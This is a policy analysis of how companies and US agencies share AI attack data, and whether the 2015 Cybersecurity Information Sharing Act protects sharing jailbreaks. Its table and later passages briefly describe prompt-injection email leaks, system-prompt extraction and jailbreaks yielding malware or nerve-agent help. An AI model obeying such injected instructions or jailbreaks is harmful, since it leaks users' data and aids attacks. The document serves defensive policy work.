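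In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for companies that want to report AI security incidents through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry. The playbook is the closest thing to a government request for an attack corpus. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) includes a checklist that covers the model's name and version, the damage, any fix, and the "adversarial prompt along with identified response content" that shows how the attack succeeded. These are many of the details missing from public corpora (see section 1).

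CISA says it validates, anonymises and adds to the information it receives, then may share it with industry, other agencies and foreign partners under the Traffic Light Protocol. All of this is voluntary. Because attack methods that are not yet public are sensitive, CISA asks companies to send them through its vulnerability reporting page. The checklist shows that CISA wants prompts, but it is not evidence that anyone has sent them. Yearly counts of the AI reports CISA received, and of those it passed on, would show whether companies use the channel.

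In its checklist, CISA also asks anyone filing a report to name the attacker's techniques using ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains ATLAS, runs a scheme that lets organisations report AI incidents and learn from anonymised versions of others' reports. A common vocabulary helps two companies recognise that they have seen the same type of attack, but like other metadata, it provides no examples for training a classifier.

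Gold Eagle, which grew out of an executive order of 2 June 2026, handles a different problem. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate finding and repairing flaws across critical infrastructure. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) explains that AI developers take part because their models can find many such flaws. An official quoted by The Record said that one aim was to stop companies from wasting resources on the same vulnerabilities.

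According to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), CISA reduced Gold Eagle's role on 14 August to sorting reports and removing duplicates before they enter VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating disclosure. Critics doubted that CERT/CC could handle so many reports and worried that a single store of undisclosed flaws would attract attackers. Gold Eagle might still receive a flaw in an AI product's ordinary code, such as one that lets an agent run commands without permission, but it was not designed to collect the prompts that make a model misbehave.

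The C2 ISAC, which telecom companies run, belongs with the other sector bodies because its natural subject is attacks on its members' networks, whatever tools the attackers use. IT-ISAC is harder to classify because it says it frequently shares AI-related intelligence but mostly describes AI as something attackers use. Its AI forums may therefore cover few or no attacks on models.

The clearest evidence that any of these bodies exchanges jailbreaks is therefore the Frontier Model Forum's account of its own work. Gray Swan's data-sharing arrangement is better documented, but it passes on contest results and does not collect attacks from companies.

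That arrangement is also the best example outside the United States, since the UK AI Security Institute receives Gray Swan's full dataset. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive of 2022 requires member states to let companies exchange cybersecurity information voluntarily. EU law defines a cyber threat to include events that could harm the users of a system "and other persons", which is arguably broad enough to cover a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, though American law is less clear.

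### What the 2015 Act protects

Before 2015, company lawyers often advised against sharing threat information because of possible lawsuits and antitrust claims. Lawfare notes that this worry discouraged sharing even where the legal risk may not have been real. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also abbreviated CISA) was meant to remove that worry.

The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government. Companies that follow its rules are exempt from antitrust liability for this sharing and protected from some lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Companies must remove personal details before sharing. Nobody can obtain the shared information through a freedom of information request, and regulators may not use it in enforcement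 against the company that shared it. CNAS adds that protection from lawsuits is stronger for information sent through Homeland Security's designated channels.

The Act is in force, but only temporarily. It expired on 30 September 2025 for more than six weeks, and lapsed again for a few days in early 2026. In September, Congress extended it to 11 December 2026 through a temporary funding bill, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The House of Representatives included a ten-year renewal in its annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Starks (2026) explains in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Senator Rand Paul will support a long renewal only if it comes with limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech.

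The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that when the Act lapses, companies stay protected for actions they took under it while it was in force. But a company that finds a jailbreak on 12 December may have to decide whether to share it without knowing if Congress will restore the Act.

Supporters of renewal predict that companies will share far less if the Act expires. CNAS cites a congressional staffer who thought the flow of threat information might fall by 80 to 90%. Outsiders could check this if ISACs published how many reports they received in the six weeks before, during and after the 2025 lapse. A short lapse might understate the effect, since many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law, and some sharing continues under private contracts. The head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, which has a direct interest in the Act's survival, co-wrote the CNAS paper.

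Companies also need somewhere to discuss threats with officials. The old framework, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), dates from 2006, and Andersen said in February that it had never explicitly covered cybersecurity. CISA was then developing its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, which Andersen said would allow working groups on particular topics and include operators that had no clear place in CIPAC. A group on AI security would fit this plan well. But even if companies could discuss a jailbreak with officials there, they still would not know whether the 2015 Act protects them when they send its text to a competitor.

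### Whether a jailbreak is a "cyber threat indicator"

The Act, which Congress wrote long before ChatGPT, does not specifically address AI. CISA's playbook says only that the Act covers AI-related information that meets that law's definitions. According to CNAS, Homeland Security updated its guidance on the Act in November 2025 without mentioning AI.

The answer therefore depends on the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), under which an indicator includes information necessary to describe "a method of defeating a security control" or a security vulnerability. A security control is a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information from unauthorised efforts to harm them. A vulnerability is anything about hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat such a control.

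| Attack | Is it an indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes an assistant leak emails | Almost certainly | It defeats controls that keep the emails confidential |
| A jailbreak reveals a secret system prompt | Probably | The operator loses confidential information |
| A jailbreak produces working malware | Arguable | The malware threatens other people's systems |
| A jailbreak produces help with a nerve agent | Doubtful | The danger is to people, not to a system or its data |

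Indirect prompt injections fit the definitions particularly well. The definition of an indicator also covers a method of causing a legitimate user to "unwittingly enable the defeat of a security control", which is close to what happens when someone asks an assistant to summarise a malicious email.

The nerve agent jailbreak could arguably be included too, because a guardrail is a technical control and a model that ignores its developer's rules has arguably lost its integrity. But in computer security, integrity usually means that nobody has altered a system or its data without permission, and a jailbreak normally leaves the model unchanged and affects one conversation. CISA's playbook also excludes AI safety topics such as risks to human life, which a cautious lawyer would notice even though the playbook does not determine what the Act means.

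Another obstacle is that the definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT to write a forbidden story may have done nothing wrong beyond breaking such a term. But the exclusion may not apply to business contracts or to a user who also commits a crime. It is also absent from the definition of a vulnerability, so a company could say that it was sharing a weakness in its model rather than reporting a user's misconduct.

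The protection is therefore clearest for prompt injections and weakest for jailbreaks that help with weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement puts more emphasis on those jailbreaks than on prompt injections, so its members may have the least legal certainty about the attacks they most need to share.

The Act may also not cover a whole corpus, because it applies to information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat. If one example and a description are enough to do that, 10,000 variations are not necessary. Harmless messages that look like attacks do not describe a threat, although Sangfor's experiment showed how much they can reduce false positives. A member could avoid the problem by sharing a finished classifier or filter, which is more likely to count as a defensive measure, but the recipient could not easily retrain it for its own users.

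Congress could settle most of this by adding methods of bypassing an AI model's safeguards to the definition of an indicator. CNAS recommends updating the Act for AI, but its main example is model copying. Jailbreaks need the change more, because laboratories already have a strong commercial reason to report copying to each other. In the meantime, Homeland Security could publish guidance with examples, although a court would not have to follow it.

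Even a clear law would only permit companies to share attack data. The Congressional Research Service mentions that Congress could instead require some companies to share, including cybersecurity firms that collect threat information. This would address free riding directly, but it might force companies like 0DIN and Lakera to hand over attacks they have paid for or built a business on, which would give them less reason to collect new ones. A milder rule could require them to report the type of each new attack and the models it affects, and to send the full text only to developers whose models are still vulnerable.
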